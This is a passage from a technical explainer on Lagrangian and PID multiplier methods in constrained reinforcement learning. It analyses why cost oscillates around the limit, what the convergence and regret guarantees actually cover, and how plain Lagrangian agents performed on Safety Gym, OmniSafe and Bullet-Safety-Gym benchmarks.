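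Their experiments broadly agree with the model. On a task where the four-legged robot walks to goals under a cost limit of 50, larger multiplier step sizes made the oscillations faster and smaller until they disappeared. The reward also fell, which the one-dimensional model can't show. On the button-pressing task, a step size of 0.1 kept cost under control but made the weight of the penalty jump between its extremes from one iteration to the next. Stooke and colleagues think this is why the robot earned less reward in the long run than with a steadier penalty.

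*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. In its simulations, a larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller. This is probably because its method uses one learning rate for both the policy and the multiplier, whereas Stooke and colleagues changed only the multiplier's. Without damping, the size of the swings in cost depends on the ratio of the two rates, and the frequency depends on their product. Doubling both rates therefore doubles the frequency of the swings without changing their size.

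### What the model leaves out

$\lambda^*$ is constant in the model, but in training it changes as the robot gets better at earning reward. Suppose the robot learns to drive the shortcut faster and its reward rises from 10 to 14. The multiplier at which the two routes tie then rises from 0.08 to 0.16. If the multiplier is 0.10 at that point, the next three batches each have a cost of 50 before it passes 0.16. Stooke and colleagues describe this as a changing upward pressure on cost, to which the multiplier has to respond.

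If the required multiplier $\lambda^*$ rises steadily by $v$ per iteration, the plain update never catches up. The multiplier can rise at the same rate only if cost stays $v/\alpha$ above the limit. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $v = 0.02$, cost would settle 2 units over the limit for as long as the rise continued. An agent can therefore violate its limit for a long time without visible oscillation.

The scale of the rewards also matters. If every reward is ten times as large, the optimal multiplier is too, and Stooke and colleagues note that training then behaves as if the step size were a tenth as large. They add that the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably during a single run. A step size that works early in training may therefore be too small later.

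The multiplier also responds to an estimate of expected cost, which varies from batch to batch. In the experiments by Stooke and colleagues, each batch had 13,312 steps, or about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps. Even if the two-route robot already had the ideal policy and took each route half the time at random, its average cost over 13 episodes would have a standard deviation of about 7. With a step size of 0.001, that moves the multiplier by about 0.007 in a typical batch, nearly a tenth of its correct value. These errors accumulate and the policy reacts to them, so new swings start even after the old ones have died down.

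Cost can also overshoot because the multiplier has fallen to zero. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.10, above the correct value, but the robot hasn't learned to drive yet. The robot stays where it is and has a cost of 0, so the multiplier falls by 0.025 per batch and reaches zero after four batches. When the robot later discovers the shortcut, it has no penalty for taking it, and cost overshoots by as much as in the first table.

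Stopping the multiplier at zero shortens the delay. Without the stop, 40 idle batches would take the multiplier from 0.10 to −0.90, and the robot would then need 36 batches at a cost of 50 to bring it back to zero. But the multiplier still doesn't rise until cost exceeds the limit. If cost rises from 5 to 24 under a limit of 25, every update lowers the multiplier or leaves it at zero. The derivative term in PID control addresses this by responding to how fast cost is rising.

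Long safe stretches often follow a large overshoot because the multiplier can rise much more in one update than it can fall. In Safety Gym, a batch's average cost can exceed a limit of 25 by up to 975 but fall short of it by at most 25. One batch with an average cost of 125 raises the multiplier as much as four batches with no unsafe steps lower it. Large overshoots are a particular risk early in training because, as Zhang and colleagues note in their paper on ADRC Lagrangian methods, policies are usually far from safe then. Closing the large initial gap between cost and limit at once requires abrupt changes in the multiplier, which the researchers associate with early cost spikes and later swings.

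### What the convergence proofs cover

All this may seem to conflict with the published proofs that Lagrangian methods converge. But the proofs are only about where training ends up.

In the proof by Tessler and colleagues, three quantities change at very different speeds. The value network, which estimates how much penalized reward will follow from a state, changes fastest, followed by the policy and then the multiplier. The proof can then treat the multiplier as fixed while the policy learns, and the policy as fully trained whenever the multiplier moves. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which limits a quantile of the cost rather than its average, uses the same argument. According to Stooke and colleagues, the convergence proof by Paternain and colleagues also needs a slow multiplier.

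A slow multiplier is useful in a proof because it keeps the policy and the multiplier from oscillating in response to each other. In the worked solution, it removed the oscillation but also produced a total violation of 1,000. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) make the corresponding criticism of Tessler and colleagues' method, that it can guarantee the final policy meets the constraint but not that the agent meets it while learning.

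The guarantee for the final policy, which relies on the policy and the multiplier learning at separate speeds, also normally requires the best policy to change smoothly as the multiplier changes. The two-route robot doesn't meet this condition, because its best policy jumps from always taking the shortcut to never taking it at a multiplier of 0.08. If the step size shrinks towards zero during training, the multiplier converges to 0.08, but the policy's cost keeps jumping between 0 and 50.

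Many other proofs therefore make a weaker claim, about the average of all the policies from training. This average is called the mixture policy. To run it, one saves the policy from every iteration and picks one at random at the start of each episode. Müller and colleagues explain that the plain method's mixture policy converges to an optimal solution, but its last iterate, the most recent policy, may not. After 1,000 batches, the two-route robot would have 502 copies of the shortcut policy and 498 of the detour policy, so the mixture's expected cost would be 25.1.

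The mixture is a perfectly good solution to the CMDP, which limits only average cost. But it requires storing every network, and someone who just keeps the last one gets no guarantee from the theorem. It also does nothing about the 502 batches in which the robot has already exceeded its limit. (Some modified algorithms do have last-iterate guarantees.)

### Violations that cancel out

Theorists often measure safety during learning by regret, which adds up how far each policy falls short of a standard. For a cost limit, there are two ways to do the sum over $K$ rounds of training:

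$$\text{signed: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr), \qquad \text{positive part: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr).$$

In the signed sum, a batch that is 25 under the limit cancels a batch that is 25 over it. The positive-part sum adds up only the amounts over the limit. For the two-route robot that jumps between its routes, the signed sum is 100 after 100 batches and still 100 after 1,000. The positive-part sum grows by 25 with every other batch, from 1,300 after 100 batches to 12,550 after 1,000.

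A method has sublinear regret if the sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round goes to zero. The robot easily passes this test under the signed measure but fails it under the positive-part measure, because its average violation by that measure stays above 12.5 per batch.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta drew attention to this difference in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). They analyzed four algorithms for learning in an unknown CMDP with finitely many states and actions. For the two that solve a linear program in every episode, they could bound the positive-part sum. For the other two, which use Lagrange multipliers, they could bound only the signed sum, which allows what they call "error cancellations".

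The multiplier update itself shows why the signed sum is the easy one. Each update raises the multiplier by at least $\alpha(J_C - d)$, with equality unless the stop at zero intervenes. Adding up all the updates gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\alpha}.$$

So if the multiplier stays bounded, the signed sum does too. For the robot, the right-hand side after 1,000 batches is $0.10/0.001 = 100$, which equals the signed sum. No similar inequality holds for the positive part, because a safe batch lowers the multiplier, so another violation can occur without pushing the multiplier past its bound.

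Efroni and colleagues believe the weaker result reflects the method and not just their analysis, and they trace it to the known convergence bounds for this kind of optimization. The linear programs are impractical for large problems because they need at least one variable for every combination of state, action and time step, which is infeasible for a robot with continuous sensor readings.

Cancellation affects reward as well. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best permitted policy, which makes its regret for that round negative. Over its first 100 batches, the two-route robot earns an average of 8.08, compared with 8.0 for the best permitted policy. It therefore appears better than optimal on the signed measure, but the extra reward comes entirely from violations.

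Müller and colleagues tested whether cancellation happens in practice. They generated random CMDPs with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made reward and safety conflict, because otherwise the constraint would be easy to meet and nothing would oscillate. The plain primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint from episode to episode, although its average error shrank. On the signed measure, it even did better than their regularized version, whose oscillations died down. Because the test environments are tiny and built to provoke the problem, the result shows that cancellation can persist, but not how large it would be on a robot task.

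They also explain why some violations are unavoidable. Without further information, an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. A bound on the positive-part sum still restricts how often serious violations can occur. If the sum is at most 20,000 over 10,000 episodes, at most 2,000 episodes can have a policy whose expected cost is 10 or more above the limit. With a signed sum of zero, 5,000 of those episodes could have policies that are 25 over the limit if the other 5,000 have policies that are 25 under it.

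## What the benchmarks measured

Müller and colleagues measured cancellation on random problems with only five states each. Since 2019, several groups have also trained plain Lagrangian agents on dozens of simulated robot tasks. In two large collections of results, a little under half of the final costs are within 20% of the limit. The rest are split fairly evenly above and below that range.

### Safety Gym's averages

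Safety Gym has 18 environments with a safety constraint, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. Point is a simple robot that turns and drives, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The tasks are to reach goals, press buttons or push a box to a target. Level 2 environments contain more unsafe objects than level 1.

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm on each environment with three random seeds and a cost limit of 25, for a total of 54 runs per algorithm. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, or about 330 batches. The Doggo robot trained for 100 million steps, or about 1,700 larger batches.

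Rewards and costs differ greatly between environments, so they can't simply be averaged. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each score by the score of PPO trained without any constraint. With $\rho$ for the cost rate, the three normalized measures are

$$\bar J = \frac{J}{J^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar M = \frac{\max(0,\; J_C - d)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}} - d}, \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{\rho}{\rho^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

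The first is the normalized return, the second the normalized violation and the third the normalized cost rate. The formula for violation leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Return and violation describe the policy at the end of training, while the cost rate covers the whole run.

Suppose unconstrained PPO ends with a cost of 125, which is 100 over the limit of 25. An agent that ends at 35 is 10 over the limit, so its normalized violation is 0.1. Agents that end at 25, 20 and 3 all have a normalized violation of 0.

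The averages over all 18 environments were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian agents removed almost all of the excess cost and gave up between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO earned much more reward but kept over half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so CPO's extra reward doesn't count in its favor. They conclude that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints".

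These averages can't show whether agents settle at the limit, because violation counts only cost above it. Suppose unconstrained PPO had a cost of 125 in every environment. TRPO-Lagrangian's normalized violation would average the reported 0.018 if the final costs of its 54 runs were normally distributed around the limit of 25 with a standard deviation of 4.5. But the average would be almost the same if 53 runs ended with a cost of 3 and one with a cost of 125. Telling these cases apart requires the cost curves for the individual environments, which Ray and colleagues plot with a dashed line at the limit.

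The cost rate can't settle the question either, because runs with very different cost curves can have the same rate. Ray and colleagues chose it because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, whether or not they exceed a limit. PPO-Lagrangian's normalized rate of 0.245 means it had about a quarter as many unsafe steps per training step as PPO.

Returns also differed widely between robots, which the average doesn't show. TRPO-Lagrangian's normalized return was 0.565 on Point and 0.374 on Car, but only 0.054 on Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.0 on Doggo, even though it trained for ten times as many steps there as on the other robots. Its violation on Doggo was 0.021, so it looks successful if judged by the safety measure alone.

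Unconstrained PPO and TRPO both learned to control Doggo, so walking itself was not the obstacle, but Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion. An agent has to learn to walk before it can trade safety against speed, and the penalty may discourage it from moving at all. Whatever the cause, Doggo's low violation isn't evidence that the agent used its cost limit to earn reward.

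Crowded environments had a similar effect. From level 1 to level 2, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.354 to 0.126 and its violation from 0.034 to 0.019.

### Final costs task by task

*On-Policy Algorithms*, from the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives the unnormalized final costs that Safety Gym's averages leave out. It covers 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. Eight are navigation tasks for the Point and Car robots. In the other six, a simulated robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost at each step where it exceeds a speed threshold.

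Eight of the 14 tasks are shown here. The last column compares PPO-Lagrangian's reward with that of unconstrained PPO.

| Task | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian cost | TRPO-Lagrangian cost | Share of PPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 958.1 | 12.1 | 19.5 | 55% |
| HalfCheetah, running | 919.2 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 43% |
| Humanoid, running | 960.4 | 5.9 | 59.6 | 73% |
| Swimmer, running | 165.3 | 28.0 | 22.2 | 54% |
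| Car Goal 1 | 58.1 | 21.7 | 26.8 | 40% |
| Car Button 1 | 374.0 | 55.5 | 37.5 | 2% |
| Point Goal 1 | 55.7 | 25.8 | 23.0 | 51% |
| Point Goal 2 | 159.3 | 41.2 | 26.0 | 8% |

Unconstrained PPO exceeds the cost limit of 25 on all 14 tasks, so the agents that finish well below 25 didn't do so because the limit was too loose to matter. If every agent had found the best permitted policy, every cost in the two Lagrangian columns would be 25.

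OmniSafe also classes RCPO, Tessler and colleagues' method, as a plain Lagrangian algorithm. The three methods and 14 tasks give 42 final costs. Of these, 14 are near the limit (between 20 and 30), 15 are below that range and 13 are above it.

Final costs are generally lower on the running tasks than on the navigation tasks. Of the 18 final costs on running tasks, 14 are below 20, three are near the limit and one is above 30. Of the 24 on navigation tasks, one is below 20, 11 are near the limit and 12 are above 30.

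### Why running robots stay below the limit

On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian left 13 units of its cost limit unused, probably because a running robot gains little from using the whole limit. Unconstrained PPO earned 2,716 more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and incurred 946 more cost, which is about 2.9 reward per unit of cost. At that rate, using the other 13 units would have added about 37 reward. That is just over 1% of the 3,262 PPO-Lagrangian earned, and less than half the standard deviation of its reward, which was 80.

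On Point Goal 1, the same calculation gives 0.42 reward per unit of cost, but PPO-Lagrangian's total reward was only 13. The 25 units of cost that the limit allows are therefore worth about 10 reward, or 80% of the total. On the five running tasks where PPO-Lagrangian finished well below the limit, 25 units of cost are worth 1% to 7% of its reward. On Swimmer, the one running task where all three methods finished near the limit, they are worth about 15%.

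These estimates are rough because they assume a straight line between two trained policies, neither of which is necessarily the best at its cost. They suggest that agents settle at the limit more reliably when the last few units of cost add a noticeable amount of reward. According to the theorem on the best permitted policy, even a tiny gain in reward puts the optimum exactly at the limit, but noise in training can hide a gain that small.

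With a speed limit, the cost also changes abruptly at the threshold. A robot that runs steadily just under the threshold has a cost of 0, and one that runs steadily just above it has a cost of 1,000. To have a cost of 25, the robot has to exceed the threshold briefly and then slow down, and it would lose hardly any reward by running slightly slower and staying under the threshold.

### Costs above the limit

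PPO-Lagrangian finished well above the cost limit on four navigation tasks (Car Button 1, Car Button 2, Point Goal 2 and Point Button 2). It earned less than 10% of PPO's reward on all four, so the high costs don't appear to be a trade for more reward. On Car Button 1, its cost was more than twice the limit and its reward was 0.33, compared with 17.5 for PPO. RCPO had a cost of 43.5 and a reward of −2.0 on the same task.

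These agents failed at both the task and the constraint. The Button tasks contain moving objects that can hit the robot and incur a cost even when it has stopped trying to press buttons. No multiplier can prevent these costs unless the robot learns to avoid the objects.

An agent can end near its cost limit without usefully trading cost for reward. TRPO-Lagrangian ended near the limit on six tasks, but it earned at least half of unconstrained TRPO's reward on only Swimmer, Car Goal 1 and Point Goal 1. On Car Button 2, another of the six, its cost was 20.4 and its reward was −1.7.

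The averages are also uncertain. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Point Goal 1 averaged 25.8, with a standard deviation of 35.0. If that average came from ten evaluations, as in OmniSafe's comparison with other libraries, its standard error would be about 11, and the policy's expected cost could easily be 15 or 37. On Humanoid, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 59.6, with a standard deviation of 117.4. Costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation twice the mean implies a few very unsafe results among many safer ones.

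Oscillation is another source of error. In a table of final costs, a run that settled at 15 looks the same as one that was still oscillating around 25 and happened to be at 15 when training ended.

Safety Gym's violation measure is lenient when applied to these results. On Car Button 1, PPO-Lagrangian was 30.5 over the limit and unconstrained PPO was 349 over, so the normalized violation is only 0.087, even though PPO-Lagrangian's cost was more than double the limit. Its normalized violation averages about 0.05 over the eight navigation tasks, although the agent exceeded the limit by at least a third on half of them. A score near zero mainly means that the agent is much safer than an unconstrained one.

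### Tuned agents end closer to the limit

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) tested agents on 16 tasks in a different physics simulator. Each of four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged ant) had four tasks: move in a circle inside a safe zone, collect apples among bombs, reach goals among obstacles, and move between two boundaries without speeding. Each task had its own cost limit, and Gronauer reports final costs as a fraction of that limit.

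The comparison includes two plain Lagrangian methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and primal-dual optimization (PDO). PDO uses a stored multiplier to weigh the reward gradient against the cost gradient in each policy update. Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the cost limit on every task, by factors of 2.5 to 39.

The following table counts the final costs from both sources. "Near" again means within 20% of the limit.

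| Source and method | Tasks | Well below | Near | Well above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe, PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| OmniSafe, TRPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| OmniSafe, RCPO | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gronauer, TRPO-Lagrangian | 16 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Gronauer, PDO | 16 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 74 | 22 | 34 | 18 |

The 20% cutoff is arbitrary, but the overall pattern doesn't depend much on it. Widening it to 25% would move five more results into the middle group.

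In Gronauer's results, 20 of 32 costs are near the limit, compared with 14 of 42 in OmniSafe's. The clearest cases are the four circle tasks, which TRPO-Lagrangian learned while using nearly all of the cost it was allowed. Its final costs were 97%, 89%, 93% and 97% of the limit, and it kept between 74% and 96% of unconstrained TRPO's return.

But Gronauer's selection of results probably explains part of the difference. For each algorithm and task, he searched over a grid of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as step sizes) and kept the setting with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit. If more cost brings more reward, this rule favors settings just under the limit. A setting with an average cost of half the limit would usually lose to one at 95%, and one at 105% would be disqualified. If every setting broke the limit, he kept the one with the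 smallest violation.

No single constraint setting worked well on every task, so Gronauer had to tune each task separately. The selected results therefore show that a well-tuned Lagrangian agent can finish just under its limit, but not how often an untuned one would.

Even after tuning, PDO exceeded the cost limit on three of the four running tasks. Its final costs were 3.6 times the limit for the ball, 3.9 for the car and 5.7 for the drone. TRPO-Lagrangian ended at 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6 times the limit on the same tasks. Gronauer explains that on these tasks cost can overshoot after only a few updates, so an algorithm has to make large corrections early in training.

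The optimizer for the multiplier may be one reason for the difference. Gronauer updated the multiplier with Adam in PDO and with ordinary gradient steps in TRPO-Lagrangian. With Adam, a very large violation doesn't necessarily raise the multiplier much more than a small one does. But the two methods also update their policies differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect.

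Benchmark results are often difficult to compare. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) partly addressed this in *GUARD* by building every safe algorithm on TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure. Differences in the results should then come from how each algorithm handles safety. They also point out that TRPO-Lagrangian has no theoretical guarantee of satisfying the constraint.

Some Lagrangian runs never settle. According to *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, none of the Lagrangian algorithms in its comparison converged on a task called Reacher. Competitors have less reason to tune a baseline than its inventors do, but the result still shows that training can completely fail to produce the behavior the theory predicts.

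### What fixed multipliers reveal

Benchmark tables usually give one final cost per task, so they don't show what would have happened at a different multiplier. For *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents at many fixed multipliers. They used the Point robot on four level 1 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, which they call Circle, Goal, Button and Push in order of increasing complexity.

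For each task they chose a wide range of multipliers, such as 25 values between 0 and 2 for Circle and 25 between 0 and 8 for Button. At each value they trained agents for 10 million steps with ten random seeds, and averaged reward and cost over the last 5% of training. They plotted both against the multiplier to get a profile of the trade-off, and estimated the optimal multiplier, $\lambda^*$, as the value where the cost curve crosses the limit of 25.

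The estimate differed from task to task, and Spoor and colleagues found no general rule for guessing it. The reward also fell as the multiplier rose past $\lambda^*$, so only values close to the crossing combined a high reward with an acceptable cost. This supports Ray and colleagues' argument that nobody can work out the right penalty before training.

(Part of the variation may be a matter of units, because Spoor and colleagues didn't adjust for the size of the rewards.)

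Agents trained at a fixed multiplier can average a cost of 25 without each having a cost of 25. If ten two-route robots trained at a fixed multiplier of 0.08, five might learn the shortcut and five the detour. Their average cost would be 25, but none of them would be near the limit. An averaged profile would look the same if every robot had a cost of 25.

When Spoor and colleagues varied the cost limit, the relationship between return and cost was almost linear on the tasks they tested, which makes the comparison with the two-route robot relevant. They had expected each further unit of cost to bring less reward than the one before. They don't know whether the linear relationship comes from how these tasks define reward and cost.

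The two-route robot has the same straight-line trade-off, so its best policy jumps between extremes and its cost oscillates without damping. A nearly straight trade-off would help explain why the results were so sensitive to the multiplier and why training oscillated, although Spoor and colleagues don't draw this connection.

### What moving multipliers add

Spoor and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian agents, which adjust the multiplier by the usual update rule, with a cost limit of 25. On Circle and Goal, these agents reached the same reward and cost as agents trained at the fixed $\lambda^*$. They did so without the search for $\lambda^*$, which had required training hundreds of agents.

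On Button and Push, PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than the agents whose multiplier was fixed at $\lambda^*$. The theory that $\lambda^*$ is the best value assumes that training finds the best policy for each multiplier, but the policy that training actually reaches depends on the path it takes.

The automatic multiplier started at 0.001, so the robot first learned its task with almost no penalty, then corrected its behavior as the multiplier rose. With a fixed multiplier, the full penalty applied from the beginning, and the robot's reward rose more slowly. A robot that doesn't yet know how to press a button gets little reward for approaching one, so a full penalty may teach it to stay away from the area.

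The early overshoot may therefore have a benefit. In a simulator, it is probably worth accepting if it leads to a better final policy. On a real robot, the same period of nearly free exploration would be the most dangerous part of training. (The Push result is the weaker of the two, because the training curves had not fully converged by the end.)

To study oscillation, Spoor and colleagues trained the agents for longer, this time with six seeds. The multiplier of PPO-Lagrangian swung noticeably during training. They also measured how often cost exceeded the limit after it had first come down to 25:

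| Task | Share of later steps above the limit | Best reward while within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 46.99 |
| Goal | 47.3% | 18.76 |
| Button | 24.4% | 5.23 |
| Push | 20.8% | 3.04 |

A cost that swings evenly around the limit is above it half of the time. On Circle and Goal, the cost was roughly centered on the limit and exceeded it in almost half of the steps. A policy picked at random from this period would have a nearly even chance of breaking the constraint.

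On Button and Push, cost was below the limit more than three quarters of the time. The percentages alone don't show whether these agents stayed safely under the limit or had rarer but larger violations. Under the plain update, the multiplier is stable over a long period only if the excesses and shortfalls cancel. For them to cancel when cost is above the limit 20.8% of the time, the average excess must be nearly four times the average shortfall.

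A version of the update with a proportional term gave a steadier multiplier, but it didn't reduce violations on every task.

Spoor and colleagues question whether violations during training should be the main concern. Lagrangian methods approach the limit only in the long run, so a designer who trains in simulation could save policies along the way and deploy the one with the highest reward among those that met the constraint. This works well when a run oscillates, because the choice of policy no longer depends on when training stops.

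Choosing the saved policy with the highest reward among those that appear to meet the cost limit favors policies whose measured cost is low by chance, because each measurement is an average over a limited number of episodes. A policy with an expected cost of 28 will sometimes have a measured cost of 24, and it will tend to earn more reward than a policy whose expected cost is 24. The designer would need to measure the chosen policy again on new episodes, and might find that it is slightly over the limit.

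## PID control of the multiplier

The plain update adjusts the multiplier late because it responds only to accumulated excess cost. Stooke and colleagues add a response to the current excess and another to the latest rise in cost. This combination is PID control, one of the most common tools in control engineering, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. As far as Stooke and colleagues know, they were the first to apply it to a learned multiplier, in 2020.

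### One update, line by line

After each batch, the algorithm takes the average episode cost $J_C$ and the previous batch's average $J_{\text{prev}}$, and computes

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta &= J_C - d \\
\partial &= \max(0,\; J_C - J_{\text{prev}}) \\
I &\leftarrow \max(0,\; I + \Delta) \\
\lambda &= \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial).
\end{aligned}$$

$\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, and $I$ is the running total of excesses and shortfalls. The designer chooses the gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, which set how strongly each quantity affects the multiplier. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, only the running total affects the multiplier, and the rule is the plain update with step size $K_I$.

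Suppose the limit is 25, the gains are $K_P = 0.01$, $K_I = 0.001$ and $K_D = 0.02$, and the stored total is 100. Cost rises from 30 to 40 in one batch and falls to 22 in the next.

| Cost | Proportional part | Integral part | Derivative part | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.115 | 0.20 | 0.465 |
| 22 | −0.03 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.082 |

The integral part alone would have given a multiplier of 0.115 and then 0.112, so the plain update would hardly have responded to either change. While cost is rising, the PID multiplier is four times as high as the integral part alone would make it. Once cost is under the limit, the proportional part is negative and brings the multiplier below the value the integral part would give alone.

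The proportional part can also lower the multiplier while cost is still above the limit. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) derives when this happens for a rule without the derivative term. The multiplier falls if the new excess is less than $K_P/(K_P + K_I)$ times the old one. With the gains given earlier, this fraction is 10/11, so after a batch with a cost of 40, any cost below about 38.6 lowers the multiplier. The plain update would keep raising it until cost fell to the limit of 25.

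The rule clamps three quantities at zero. The clamp on $I$ does the same job as the clamp in the plain update. The clamp on $\lambda$ prevents a negative multiplier but does not change the stored total $I$. If cost had fallen from 40 to 0 instead of 22, the three parts would have added up to −0.16 and the multiplier would have been 0. The stored total would still have been 90, so the integral part would have contributed 0.09 as soon as cost returned to 25.

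Because of the stop on $\partial$, the derivative part opposes rises in cost but doesn't slow falls. It can also raise the multiplier before the agent breaks the limit. Suppose the stored total is 0 and cost rises from 5 to 15. The proportional part is −0.10 and the derivative part is 0.20, so the multiplier is 0.10, although cost is still 10 units under the limit. The plain update would leave the multiplier at 0.

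### Noisy costs and large multipliers

A multiplier that responds to each batch's cost also responds to the noise in it. The two-route robot's average cost over 13 episodes has a standard deviation of about 7 even if its policy never changes. With $K_P = 0.01$, this noise moves the multiplier by about 0.07 in a typical batch through the proportional term, nearly as much as the multiplier's correct value of 0.08. The one-sided derivative term is worse because it responds only to increases in cost, so random decreases don't cancel random increases. With $K_D = 0.02$, noise would raise the multiplier by about 0.08 on average.

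Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth both inputs. The proportional part uses a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value and takes 5% from the new batch, which would reduce the robot's standard deviation from 7 to about 1. The derivative part uses a similar average with 90%, and compares costs 15 iterations apart rather than one. Smoothing delays the response, so the real controller is slower than the two worked steps suggest. (The researchers also scale costs by 1/10, so their gains aren't directly comparable to the ones used here.)

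Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give positive predictions at the same rate for ten demographic groups. With an unsmoothed proportional term, higher values of $K_P$ made the multipliers noisier and training unstable. With heavy smoothing, the classifier met the constraints about as well as with the plain update, did so sooner, and reached a training accuracy of 92.4% instead of 89%.

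A large multiplier causes a different problem. The policy follows the reward gradient minus $\lambda$ times the cost gradient, so at $\lambda = 9$ the penalty can make each policy step many times longer than usual. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole gradient by $1 + \lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\bigl(\nabla J - \lambda \nabla J_C\bigr) = (1-u)\,\nabla J - u\,\nabla J_C, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

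Dividing the policy gradient by $1 + \lambda$ keeps its direction but makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. The weights are 0.1 and 0.9 at $\lambda = 9$, and about 0.68 and 0.32 at $\lambda = 0.465$. A very high multiplier therefore nearly stops the agent from learning about reward.

The algorithm also trains separate networks to predict future reward and future cost. A single network that predicts penalized reward, as in the method of Tessler and colleagues, would become out of date whenever the multiplier jumped. The plain baseline in the 2020 experiments uses the same rescaling, so those comparisons mostly isolate the effect of the control rule.

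### Where the damping comes from

In the oscillator equation for the plain update, friction comes only from the curvature of reward and cost. The proportional term adds friction of its own. The derivation starts from the same equation for the policy's parameters, $\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g$. Differentiating it gives

$$\ddot{x} = -A\,\dot{x} - \dot{\lambda}\,\nabla g.$$

The multiplier is now $\alpha$ times the accumulated excess plus $\beta$ times the current excess, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ correspond to $K_I$ and $K_P$. Its rate of change is

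$$\dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g + \beta\, \dot{g} = \alpha\, g + \beta\, \nabla g^{\top} \dot{x}.$$

Substituting this into the previous equation gives

$$\ddot{x} + \bigl(A + \beta\, \nabla g\, \nabla g^{\top}\bigr)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\, \nabla g = 0.$$

The added matrix $\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ can't produce negative friction, because $v^{\top}\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top} v = (\nabla g^{\top} v)^2$ for any velocity $v$. In Platt and Barr's energy argument, the system loses an extra $\beta\,\dot{g}^2$ of energy per unit of time. This added friction is strongest when cost is changing quickly, and a policy change that doesn't affect cost meets no extra resistance.

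When the two-route robot adjusts its share of shortcuts gradually, nothing damps the oscillation under the plain update, so its cost swings between about 12 and 38 forever. With $K_I = 0.001$ as before and $K_P = 0.01$, its cost peaks between 30 and 31, and after 22 batches it stays within one unit of 25.

The proportional term alone can't hold the robot at its cost limit. At the limit, the excess is 0, so the proportional term is also 0 and the integral term has to supply the whole correct multiplier of 0.08. To do that, the excesses have to add up to 80 units, with or without the proportional term. Without an integral term, the robot would need a permanent excess of 8 units to keep the multiplier at 0.08. The proportional term also doesn't remove the steady lag behind a rising $\lambda^*$, since only the integral term can keep rising with it.

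The damping also depends on the policy changing gradually. If the robot switches to the best route before every batch, its multiplier jumps between 0.275 and 0 with these gains, and its cost alternates between 50 and 0 from the start.

The derivative term works more like added mass. With $\kappa$ for its strength and $\mathbf{1}$ for the identity matrix, the equation without the proportional term becomes

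$$\bigl(\mathbf{1} + \kappa\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\bigr)\,\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \bigl(\alpha\, g + \kappa\,\dot{x}^{\top}\nabla^2 g\,\dot{x}\bigr)\nabla g = 0.$$

The matrix in front of the acceleration acts as added mass, which makes cost harder to accelerate. For the gradual robot, $K_D = 0.02$ slows the initial rise from 2 units per batch to about 1.3 and shrinks the swings from 13 units to about 10. The swings continue in this model because added mass doesn't damp them as friction would. The extra force in the last bracket depends on how cost curves along the direction of movement, and it can help or hinder the pull towards the limit. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative method may be prone to instability.

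### The 2020 experiments

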